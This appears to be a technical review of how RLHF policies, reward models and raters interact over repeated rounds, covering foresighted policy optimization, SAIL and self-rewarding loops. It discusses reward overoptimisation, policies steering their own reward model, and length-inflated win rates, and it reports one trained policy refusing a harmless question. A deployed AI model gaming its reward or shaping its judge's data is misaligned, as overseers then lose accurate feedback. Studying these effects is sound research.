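In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The leader knows how the follower will respond and allows for it. Finding the leader's best choice is a bilevel optimisation problem, because it contains the follower's optimisation problem.

Papers on RLHF differ on whether the policy or the reward model moves first. In Gauthier and colleagues' account, the policy moves first, and the reward model is the best fit to the resulting outputs. They report that STA-RLHF, a 2024 method, used the same order, while PARL, a framework that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published the same year, put the reward model first. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also puts the reward model first.

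The objective depends on whether the policy or the reward model leads. If the policy leads, it maximises the learned reward it will receive after the reward model is refitted. If the reward model leads, it minimises its prediction error on the outputs of the policy that will be trained against it, which makes it performatively optimal. Ordinary retraining has no leader and can settle only at a stable point.

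If every refit would recover the true reward, a leading policy has the same objective as a policy trained on the true reward. A leading reward model can still end up wrong, because it can lower its error by changing which pairs the policy generates.

### The steering term

Let ω be the policy's parameters and θ*(ω) the reward parameters that best fit its outputs. The leading policy maximises F(ω), its average learned reward under θ*(ω) minus the KL penalty. Changing ω affects F in two ways, so the chain rule gives

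gradient of F = ordinary policy gradient + steering term

The ordinary policy gradient holds the reward model fixed. The steering term is the rate at which θ* changes with ω, multiplied by the rate at which the average learned reward changes with θ*.

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term as a bonus or charge on each output. They use the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that measures how far a fit would move if one data point counted slightly more. For an output y it is

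I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

where ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the loss on y with respect to θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The leading policy then behaves as if each output earned

r(y) + ḡ · I(y)

where ḡ is the average gradient of the learned reward over the policy's outputs. The second term is positive if labelling more outputs like y would raise the learned reward of the policy's outputs in general. The formula requires a strongly convex loss, so that each policy has one best-fitting reward model.

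### Why should influence over the judge help?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that allowing for the next retraining discourages a policy from exploiting its influence over the reward model. The policy controls which outputs raters see, but not how they rate them. If the reward model overrates an output, producing more of it leads to ratings that lower the output's score at the next retraining. A policy that allows for this therefore avoids overrated outputs and produces more of the underrated ones.

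This argument is exactly right when raters give each output a numerical score and the reward model is a linear function with an intercept, fitted by least squares without regularisation. The intercept makes the fitted errors average zero, so the policy's average learned reward after refitting equals its average true reward. A leading policy therefore maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, even if the linear function fits badly. The bonus ḡ · I(y) also equals the true reward of y minus its learned reward, so the learned reward and the bonus add up to the true reward for every output.

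A practical problem is that the developer needs an output's true reward to compute its bonus. A developer who had the true reward for every output could train the policy on it directly and wouldn't need a reward model.

The argument also weakens when raters compare outputs, because the intercept cancels out of every comparison. In the number-line example, the true reward is y − y²/2. If both outputs in each pair come from a policy with mean m, the fitted slope is 1 − m, so the policy's average learned reward is m(1 − m). Its average true reward, relative to the reference policy's, is m − m²/2. For a policy with foresight, the learned reward therefore understates the gain from moving right, because each step right flattens the fitted line.

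Gauthier and colleagues assume instead that the second output in each pair comes from a fixed reference policy. The pairs' average midpoint is then m/2, so the slope is 1 − m/2 and the average learned reward is m − m²/2, which equals the true gain. The table is for κ = 9 (a weak KL penalty) and policy steps small enough for ordinary retraining to converge.

| Source of each pair | Mean with ordinary retraining | Mean with foresight | Best mean |
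|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs from the current policy | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| One output from the reference policy | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Foresight removes the error in the second row but creates one in the first. With a fixed reference, the fitted line reflects the average slope between the start and the current policy, so ordinary retraining keeps moving the policy to the right even after the true reward has begun to fall. When both outputs come from the current policy, the line already has the correct local slope, and foresight makes the policy hold back to keep the line steep. This is the harmful kind of influence over the judge, and it reduces the gain in true reward by about a quarter.

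Even with a fixed reference, foresight may not stop retraining from making the policy worse. In the earlier example where better presentation reduced accuracy, the policy starts at q = 0.5 and the best value is 0. With small steps and a weak penalty, ordinary retraining against a fixed reference at 0.5 settles at q = 0.78. With foresight it settles at 0.64, which is better but still worse than the start.

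### The claim of alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues expect training without the steering term to lead to what they call "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining on those outputs then either reinforces the errors or corrects them too late, after the policy has moved on to others.

Their proof that ordinary retraining ends at a poor policy covers only a narrow case, in which the reward is linear with no intercept and the policy produces a single output each round, a vector that points in the same direction as the reward weights. Refitting to that output can change the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The policy therefore stays on the line where it started, and it stops beyond the best point on that line. With the constants from the team's linear simulation and typical starting weights, it would earn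 about 4 out of 10.

At that point the learned reward is almost exactly right for the only output the policy produces, so the problem resembles incomplete learning. If the outputs varied randomly around their mean and the fit included an intercept, the weights would follow the gradient of the true reward, and the policy could move towards the best output. The proof shows that ordinary retraining can fail badly, but not that the missing steering term is the general cause.

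### A correction that developers can compute

Gauthier and colleagues call their remedy foresighted policy optimization (FPO). It adds the steering bonus, multiplied by a constant γ, to the learned reward. Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so they make three simplifications:

- They replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix.
- They replace ḡ, the average over all outputs, with the gradient of the learned reward for the output itself.
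- They use the current reward model instead of the refitted one.

With squared loss, the bonus becomes

−(r(y) − true reward of y) × ‖∇r(y)‖²

This "relaxed" version penalizes the policy for overrated outputs and rewards it for underrated ones. It ignores how an output affects the scores of other outputs, which caused both the benefit and the harm in the number-line example. It also gives the policy direct access to the true reward. In the linear simulation, γ is 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² equals 12 at the best output. The policy's objective there is 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned reward, so it's unsurprising that FPO ends near the best output.

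A second version, "lookahead", doesn't need the true reward. It estimates the error from the change in an output's score between two successive reward models, because if the latest refit lowered the score, the previous score was probably too high. For comparisons, it uses the change in the reward gap. The estimate is indirect because the refit used other outputs, and its effect on a new one depends on how the reward model generalises.

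### How well it worked

In the main simulation, each output was a point in 10 dimensions and the true reward was a single bump of height 10. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent outputs, 5 of them new. Ordinary retraining first approached the best point and then drifted away. Relaxed FPO converged to that point, and the result held across five random seeds.

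But ordinary retraining also did well once Gauthier and colleagues changed the reward model or its data. The collapse largely disappeared when the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Enlarging the store of recent outputs from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping every output since the start let ordinary retraining approach the best point. A developer could try a larger reward model and keeping every output first, since neither needs access to the true reward during policy updates.

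The loss in the simulation violated the theory's assumption of strong convexity, with a direction of negative curvature at all 81 points where the team measured it. The relaxed correction still changed the policy in nearly the same direction as the version with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers. The reward model picked one, with or without a correction, and the policy trained to imitate it. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from the frozen starting model. Only the reward model's final linear layer was trained.

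A larger Qwen model judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO and ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO and ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed FPO and lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The large win for relaxed FPO isn't a fair test of foresight, because its policy used the true preference for all eight candidates, whereas ordinary training learned from one comparison per prompt. Choosing candidates by the true preference alone would be a useful control.

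Lookahead, the version a developer could use, has a small advantage of 41 extra wins, or 5% of the questions. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the p-value doesn't account for differences between random seeds. In a check against the true preferences, the lookahead estimate had the right sign for 93% of candidates. The correction changed the selected answer in 45% of rounds.

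The "true preference" was also unusual because it came from a frozen copy of the starting model and favoured answers to which that model gave a high probability. Relaxed FPO may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. The questions also measured truthfulness, which the simulated rater never judged. Some of the published examples suggest more caution rather than more knowledge. For example, when asked what percentage of the brain people use, the relaxed-FPO policy replied that it couldn't provide that information. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

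### When the reward model moves first

PARL and SAIL reverse the order by training the reward model to minimise the log loss on pairs written by the policy that is optimal for that reward model. Solving this directly requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which Ding and colleagues consider impractical for models with billions of parameters. They avoid these derivatives by using the identity behind DPO, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. This reduces the two-level problem to a single-level search for the policy whose implied reward best predicts raters' choices between its own outputs.

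The gradient has two parts. One is the usual DPO gradient on fresh pairs. The other changes how often the policy writes each pair and favours pairs on which its predictions have a low loss. Ordinary online DPO omits the second part, and Ding and colleagues argue that this leads to worse alignment.

However, the second part is generally not zero when the reward is correct. In the compound-interest example with β = 0.25, the correct reward gap of 1 leads to a policy that writes worked examples 86% of the time. Most of its pairs then contain two worked examples, and if raters choose between those at random, each pair has a loss of 0.69. A pair with only one worked example has a loss of 0.58, because the choice is partly predictable.

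The SAIL objective therefore favours a policy that writes more mixed pairs. At its optimum, the reward gap is 0.65 and the share of worked examples is 60%, which reduces the average loss from 0.666 to 0.646. The reward model can represent the true reward exactly here, but the optimum is at a wrong reward because raters' choices are easier to predict when the policy writes the worse answer more often. The true reward is a stable point of ordinary online DPO.

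### When does SAIL converge?

Ding and colleagues list provable convergence to the ground truth among their contributions, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, write that SAIL lacked a formal convergence analysis and try to provide one. They study log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(ω · ψ), where ψ is a vector of features of the prompt and response with norm at most 1. This describes a language model in which only the last layer is trained.

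The analysis depends on whether the objective is strongly concave, which is strong convexity turned upside down. Such an objective has a single peak, and gradient ascent with suitable steps finds it. Wu and colleagues claim that the SAIL objective has this property as long as

β × (distance of ω from its starting value) < 0.174

This region is small. The features of two responses can differ by at most 2, so the implied reward gap between them stays below 0.35. The implied preferences then stay between about 41% and 59%, so a reward model in this region can't represent raters who choose worked examples 73% of the time. With β = 0.25, the share of worked examples couldn't exceed 31%.

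Even this claim is too strong. Because of a sign error, the proof treats a term that reduces concavity as one that increases it. With the sign corrected, the bound doesn't establish concavity at any distance. The compound-interest example meets the theorem's assumptions if the feature is 1 for worked examples and 0 for definitions, but its objective isn't concave at the starting policy, where the second derivative is about +0.014.

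### Adding a reverse-KL penalty

To extend the guarantee, Wu and colleagues subtract a second penalty:

γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The result is called SAIL-RevKL. Its KL penalty averages over the reference policy's responses, rather than over the current policy's as the usual penalty does. It therefore penalizes the policy most for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy often writes.

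For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of this penalty is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the features vary across its responses. Wu and colleagues assume that this variation is at least a fixed positive amount throughout a bounded region around the start. Subtracting the penalty then adds downward curvature everywhere in the region, and if γ is large enough, this outweighs any upward curvature in the SAIL objective. This reasoning holds despite the sign error, although the paper's formula for how large γ must be may be wrong.

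Gradient ascent then converges to the peak of the penalised objective, which can be far from the policy that the true reward would produce. In the compound-interest example, γ = 0.25 makes the objective concave everywhere. Its peak has a reward gap of only 0.18 and an 18% share of worked examples, compared with 60% for SAIL without the penalty and 86% for the true reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss in the original SAIL objective is at most proportional to (γ/μ)², where μ is the minimum curvature. But the developer can't make γ tiny, because the objective is concave only if γ is large enough. The bound also doesn't cover the gap between the SAIL objective and the true reward.

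The paper gives these rates for the number of samples, ignoring some logarithmic factors:

| Method | Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL-RevKL | Objective within ε of its peak | (1/ε) log(1/ε) |
| SAIL-RevKL | Average squared gradient of about ε | 1/ε² |
| General bilevel methods, including PARL | Local convergence | 1/ε³ |

Reducing ε tenfold would therefore take a little over 10 times as many samples in the first row, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third. The third rate comes from earlier work on general bilevel problems, so it isn't a measurement of how PARL performs.

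The first rate also depends on how evenly the objective curves. Let L be the largest curvature. The paper's error bound shrinks from step to step only if L/μ is below about 1.62, so the objective must curve almost equally in all directions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the value of L they can derive is too large to be useful, and assume a small enough one instead. Standard results for strongly concave objectives give similar rates for any ratio, so the limit on L/μ seems to be a weakness of the proof, not the algorithm.

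### Does the penalty help in practice?

Wu and colleagues first tested SAIL-RevKL on four simulated robot tasks. It did better than SAIL by 0.09 to 0.87 standard deviations, depending on the task. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

They then trained language models and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in two existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

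| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22% | 23% | 34% |

The win rates leave out ties, which matter for Phi-3. SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. SAIL-RevKL's average score from GPT-4 was also slightly lower, so the penalty produced more wins but not clearly better answers overall.

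These models were trained with adapters throughout the network, which the theory doesn't cover. In a test closer to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer. With the best of three values of γ, the win rate rose from 1% to 4% for Qwen, from 16% to 23% for Phi-3 and from 5% to 13% for Llama 3. Phi-3's losses rose too, from 40% to 43%. Choosing the best γ after seeing the results also favours the new method.

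The gains fit the theory but don't confirm its explanation. A reverse-KL penalty also keeps the policy near the reference policy and preserves variety in its outputs, and either effect could improve the answers even if the objective never became concave. Measuring the curvature during last-layer training, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their simulation, would test the explanation more directly.

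## What changes when the judge is influenced by the model?

So far, the true reward has stayed fixed while the policy's outputs changed. But human raters may get used to the model's style and come to prefer it. A developer may also save money by letting the reward model or the policy label new outputs. In both cases the model's errors can enter the training data, and whether the feedback loop corrects them depends on how much of each judgement is independent of the model.

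### Labels that partly repeat the model's opinion

Let w* be the reward gap between two responses according to people whom the model hasn't influenced, and w the gap in the current reward model. Suppose the labels reflect a mixture of the two, in which the model's opinion has a share a. With enough labels, refitting gives

w ← (1 − a)w* + aw

Subtracting w* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by a. The reward model therefore converges to w* if 0 ≤ a < 1 and stays at its starting value if a = 1.

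In the compound-interest example, the true gap was 1, but an unlucky first batch led the reward model to estimate it at −1.1. With a = 0.5, the next three refits give estimates of −0.05, 0.48 and 0.74. With a = 0.9, the reward model doesn't prefer the right response until round eight.

Label noise keeps the gap varying around w*, as in the earlier loops. The gap's standard deviation here is σ/√(1 − a²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one refit. At a = 1, nothing pulls the gap back, so the errors add up and the reward model drifts without settling.

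### How raters' standards could move

Raters see the policy's outputs, not the reward model's scores, so the reward model can influence them only through the policy. If it overrates a style, the policy writes in that style more often, and raters may grow to like it. Raters may also become stricter about everything, which would lower numerical ratings but leave comparisons unchanged.

The recursion also assumes that raters keep their original standards and only lean towards the model. Suppose instead that each round permanently moves their standards 10% of the way towards the model's. After the unlucky first batch, their gap falls from 1 to 0.79. Refitting the reward model then gives 0.79 too, and since it now agrees with the raters, nothing moves either back. Even a small influence can therefore do lasting damage unless raters have a fixed standard to return to, in which case the effect of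 a large one fades too.

New raters could supply that fixed standard. In every round, a developer could ask both new and experienced raters to judge the same set of old pairs. If the experienced raters' choices drift away from the new raters' choices, exposure has probably changed the experienced raters' standards. The experiments described below use labels from models, so they don't show how large *a* is for people.

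### The stable-signal principle

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt studies feedback too strong for the usual convergence theorem. He assumes that when a system uses a predictor h, the average outcome for an item x is

c f*(x) + b h(x)

The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the predictor. Its strength is c, and the strength of the feedback is b. For example, suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The stable signal is the video's quality, but a high prediction also increases viewing time because the platform displays the video more prominently.

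Retraining replaces the predictions h with cf* + bh, where f* is the stable signal. If b is between −1 and 1, this converges to f* multiplied by c/(1 − b). For stronger feedback, Hardt adds a penalty δ on the size of the predictions, which divides every refit by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so δ = 2b is enough for any positive b. The resulting predictions are all the same multiple of the stable signal, so they have the wrong scale but rank the items correctly.

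His main theorem replaces the penalty with rescaling. If the developer rescales the predictor to a fixed size before each use, the predictor converges to the direction of f* however large b is, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(b + c), where φ is the angle between the predictor and f*. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, a predictor that starts at 90° to f* is within 14° of it after 20 rounds.

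The penalty and rescaling results are for squared loss, but Hardt shows that retraining without a penalty follows the same recursion under logistic loss if the feedback acts on the log-odds. The recursion therefore also applies to Bradley–Terry comparisons in which the raters' reward gap is cw* + bw.

Getting only the direction right is less useful in RLHF than in ranking videos, because the reward's scale determines how far the policy moves. With c = 1 and b = 0.5, every reward gap doubles, which has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the compound-interest example with β = 0.25, the share of worked examples would rise from 86% to 99.7%.

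The ranking can also go wrong if feedback is stronger for some features than for others. Suppose raters' stable weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for a friendly tone, and exposure raises their weight on tone by half of the reward model's weight on tone but leaves their weight on accuracy unchanged. The reward model's weight on tone then settles at 1.2, above its weight of 1 on accuracy. Retraining also preserves any bias in the stable signal f*, such as a long-standing tendency to overrate long answers.

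The theorems also assume unlimited data, a model that can represent the combined signal, and outputs that continue to cover every relevant case. They remove the limit on feedback strength but don't solve misspecification or incomplete learning.

### Language models trained on generated text

The same recursion describes a language model that trains on a mixture of human text and its own output. If λ is the share of generated text, each round multiplies the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of human text by λ. With 10% human text, the difference falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. Hardt proves that the difference still goes to zero if the human share shrinks over time, provided the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. A share that falls like 1/t meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/t² leaves a permanent error.

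If each round instead adds the same amounts of human and generated text to a growing pool, the error shrinks at the slow rate described earlier for pooled data. The feedback slope is then the share of the text that is generated.

These results don't account for sampling error. A finite sample of generated text may by chance not include a rare expression, and then only human text can bring it back.

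### Can a reward model label its own training data?

In the recursion, the model's labels reproduce its uncertainty, so a response that it gives a 60% chance of winning is labeled the winner 60% of the time. In practice, developers usually record the higher-scoring response as the winner every time, which makes self-labels much harder to correct.

Suppose people choose the worked example 73% of the time, but the reward model prefers the definition. If the model supplies half the labels, only 37% of all labels favor the worked example, so the refitted model still prefers the definition and the next round gives the same result. To reverse the error, people have to supply more than 68% of the labels. If they chose the worked example 88% of the time, they would need to supply more than 57%, and even if they always chose it, they would need to supply more than half. Labels on similar pairs could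 correct the error sooner.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, tested how well self-labels can supplement a small set of original labels. They trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset's comparisons, used it to score the remaining pairs, and kept those on which it seemed confident, which at first meant that one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, later selecting pairs by the difference between the two scores. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama 3 8B reward models on held-out comparisons.

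| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant dialogues) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across three models and these four datasets, self-labelling raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points, to 0.3 points below the accuracy from training on all the original labels. People provided those labels, except in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did.

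Self-labels contain no new information about what people prefer, so something else must explain the gain. The first labels may teach the model a rule that it applies inconsistently, and training on its most confident judgements could make it apply that rule more consistently. The extra training may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The first round of self-labelling added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least, and it made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worse on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute this to too many easy pairs, and accuracy rose again when they switched to harder ones. The drop also contradicts their convergence theorem, which states that accuracy never falls as long as more than half of the confident labels are correct. The proof assumes that training on such labels can't make the model worse, but a model that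 is right 70% of the time could well get worse by training on labels that are right 60% of the time.

The responses came from existing datasets, and policy training began only after the reward model was finished. The experiment therefore shows that self-labels can help on a fixed set of outputs. It doesn't test whether the labels stay reliable as a policy's outputs become less like those in the set.

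### Where self-rewarding stops helping

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and judge them. They first trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process.

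Over two rounds of self-labelling, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, without any added human judgements. But humans had ranked answers from an existing dataset, so this agreement doesn't measure how well the model judged its own new answers. The average answer became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

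Longer responses account for much of the apparent progress in a later replication. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran four with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length.

| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
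|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, uncorrected | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% | – |
| Mistral, corrected | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – |
| Llama, uncorrected | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Llama, corrected | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |

Mistral's corrected win rate peaked after one round and then lost most of its gain, while Llama's was still rising after four rounds. A developer who watched only the uncorrected figures would have thought both loops were improving.

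Mistral was a poor judge. It was about 60% accurate on a standard test of reward models, and a version with weaker initial training was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues also compared the scores the weaker version wrote, when asked to judge, with the implicit reward from DPO. The two disagreed on about half of the new pairs.

Llama's loop had a different problem in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over the rounds. This loss of variety can stall any loop, and a better judge can't remove it if all the answers are nearly equally good. When Wang and colleagues let the starting model supply the rejected answer whenever its worst answer scored lower, the uncorrected win rate after four rounds was 29.1%, compared with 19.7%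 without the change.

Better judges also improved the results. Scores from a separate 13-billion-parameter judge worked better than Llama's own, while those from a 6-billion-parameter judge worked about as well. For the weaker Mistral, an outside reward model raised the final corrected win rate from 10.7% to 15.9%. But Zhou and colleagues reached 24.9% without outside labels by training the model's two internal judges to agree and using only the pairs on which they agreed. Their method also corrected for length and used several judging prompts, so agreement may not explain the whole gain.

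Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse an extreme case, where a model's reward for a response is the logarithm of its own probability of writing it. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model, meaning one that is unsure which response it favours, fades exponentially over the rounds. The theorem doesn't show that the favoured response is a good one.

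If the KL penalty has β = 1 and is measured against the previous round's policy, as in their set-up, the exact update squares the odds between any two responses. In the compound-interest example, the odds in favour of a bare definition go from 9:1 to 81:1 and then 6,561:1, even though raters prefer the worked example. The model becomes more certain in every round, and its starting probabilities alone determine which response it converges to.

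Something similar happens when models revise answers without training. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that self-revision added little after the first round, and recommended spending the computation on independent samples or external checks.

### How much fresh outside judgement is enough?

If the model's labels reproduce its uncertainty and people's standards have a fixed component, any constant share of fresh human judgement above zero is eventually enough, and the share determines how long this takes. The next table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the error tenfold when each refit uses only the latest labels, and the noise that remains. It also gives the factor by which pooling labels multiplies the number of rounds.

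| Human share | Rounds, latest labels | Remaining noise, latest labels | Increase in rounds, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.15σ | 100 times |
| 20% | 11 | 1.67σ | 100,000 times |
| 10% | 22 | 2.3σ | 10 billion times |
| 1% | 230 | 7.1σ | 10¹⁰⁰ times |

People would have to supply about 37% of the labels to reduce the error tenfold in a project with five rounds, and about 21% in one with ten, even if the project discarded old labels. If the model always labels its preferred response as the winner, people have to supply more than half the labels on any pair it gets wrong.

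A smaller share of human labels may be enough if the first reward model is already mostly right. On HH-RLHF, Huang and colleagues reached 71.8% accuracy with 60% of the human labels plus self-labelling, slightly more than the 70.5% they got from all the human labels alone. But their outputs never changed. In a loop where the outputs do change, the most valuable human labels are those on the policy's newest kinds of answers, which the earlier labels cover least.

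## What have experiments with repeated rounds found?

To test the loop fully, a developer would have to pay human raters in every round, then pay more raters to check whether the policy had really improved. Most researchers simulate the raters instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then tracked how the gold model scored a policy as it learned from a smaller model. Wolf and colleagues extended this set-up from one round to four.

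A gold model makes the true reward easy to measure only because its scores are defined as the true reward. Its mistakes therefore count as correct, and its scoring never changes. Lambert, in lecture slides on RLHF, adds that a reward model trained on a gold model's labels is a proxy for another proxy, so reward models trained on human labels may go wrong in slightly different ways.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

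Wolf and colleagues used a Pythia model with 410 million parameters as the policy. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. A reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, learned from these choices. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Most configurations had eight random seeds. For each seed and configuration, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours. This helps explain why the models were so small.

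The KL penalty hardly restrained the policies, some of which moved more than 200 nats from the starting policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). With β at 0.0001, moving 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, 200 nats make each token about 2.2 times as likely on average as under the starting policy. The number of PPO steps, instead of the penalty, limited how far a policy moved.

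After one round, overoptimisation was severe. Beyond a distance of about 200 nats, the true reward collapsed to below zero on the gold model's scale. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward even at these distances, whichever way Wolf and colleagues combined the data.

The experiments varied how to combine the comparisons from different rounds, how to combine the reward models, and where to start each new policy. The table compares the options after four rounds.

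| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Highest true reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Comparisons | Fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Comparisons | Latest round only | Much better than a single round, but worse than pooling |
| Reward model | Latest model only | About as good as averaging |
| Reward model | Average or lowest score of all models | Close to pooling, but only with the larger reward models |
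| Reward model | One model with averaged weights | About as good as the latest model |
| Starting policy | Original model | Most robust |
| Starting policy | Mixture of the last policy and its own starting point | Steady improvement, but no rescue for badly overoptimised runs |
| Starting policy | Last policy | Average true reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

### More data or older data?

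Training on the latest round alone also improved on the first round, though by less than pooling did. It didn't overshoot, so the advantage of pooling doesn't clearly support the theory that old comparisons stop the loop from overshooting. The exact policy update would have been extremely sensitive at this β, so the lack of large swings suggests that stopping PPO early kept the feedback manageable.

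Pooling also gave the reward model about 4,000 comparisons to train on by round four, while the other options gave it 1,000. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to the earlier finding that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation. The fixed-size sample is a fairer test of old data because it replaces about three quarters of the newest comparisons with older ones. It did slightly better than using only the newest, so the old comparisons were worth at least as much as the new ones they replaced. The larger gain from pooling probably came from the number of comparisons. A developer could check this by collecting 4,000 new comparisons in the last round and leaving out the old ones, though labelling would then cost more than with pooling.

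The baseline that used the latest data and restarted from the original model had only four seeds, so small differences from it are less certain. Sampling from old rounds gave similar results whether the sample covered every instruction exactly once or repeated some and missed others.

### Averaging models instead of data

Averaging reward models trained on separate rounds could avoid retraining on a growing dataset. If the reward is linear and fitted by least squares, and the rounds are equally informative, the average of the separate fits equals the fit to all the data.

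With the neural reward models, by contrast, averaging the scores of all the models so far worked no better than using the latest model alone, and averaging their weights made a difference only at moderate distances from the starting policy. Both methods worked less well than pooling the data. One likely reason is that each model was trained on outputs from a different policy. A linear model that has learned nothing about some direction can be given zero weight in that direction when the models are combined. But a neural network still produces a score for unfamiliar text, and a plain average counts that score as much as one from a model trained on similar text.

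When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging their scores and worst-case optimisation both came close to pooling by round four. In worst-case optimisation, the policy's reward is the lowest score from any of the reward models, including those trained on other policies' outputs. Larger models may score unfamiliar answers more sensibly, which would make their combined scores more useful. But every reward model in an ensemble has to score every answer during policy training, so an ensemble saves less computation than it seems to.

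### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the original model in every round discards both the previous policy's training and its mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last policy, it overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, even though new comparisons kept arriving. They attribute this to a loss of variety after prolonged training.

That explanation fits the theory. In the compound-interest example, an unlucky first batch cut the share of worked examples from 10% to 0.14%. Even if the next reward model has the correct gap of 1, the gradient that raises the share is about 66 times weaker for the damaged policy than for the original one, because it is proportional to the share times one minus the share. A correct reward model can therefore come too late to help a policy that has stopped producing alternatives.

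Restarting also brings the experiment closer to the convergence theorem's condition that the same reward model always leads to the same data.

The middle option starts each round from an interpolation between the weights of the last policy and those of the model that policy started from. Its average true reward rose from round to round, and it gained a lot from the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite that gain to support their hypothesis that interpolation could match or beat full restarts after more rounds, but four rounds are too few to tell. The results favour restarting for a short project, and developers who want to continue from an earlier policy should check that it hasn't already overoptimised.

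### Why the gains shrank

With pooled data and restarts, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's in each round, but most configurations gained little after round three. This looks like convergence, but there are other explanations.

One factor is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the pool starts at 1,000 comparisons and grows by 1,000 each round, the error falls to 71% of its initial value in round two, 58% in round three and 50% in round four. Most of the reduction comes in round two, and this would happen even without any feedback between the policy and the reward model.

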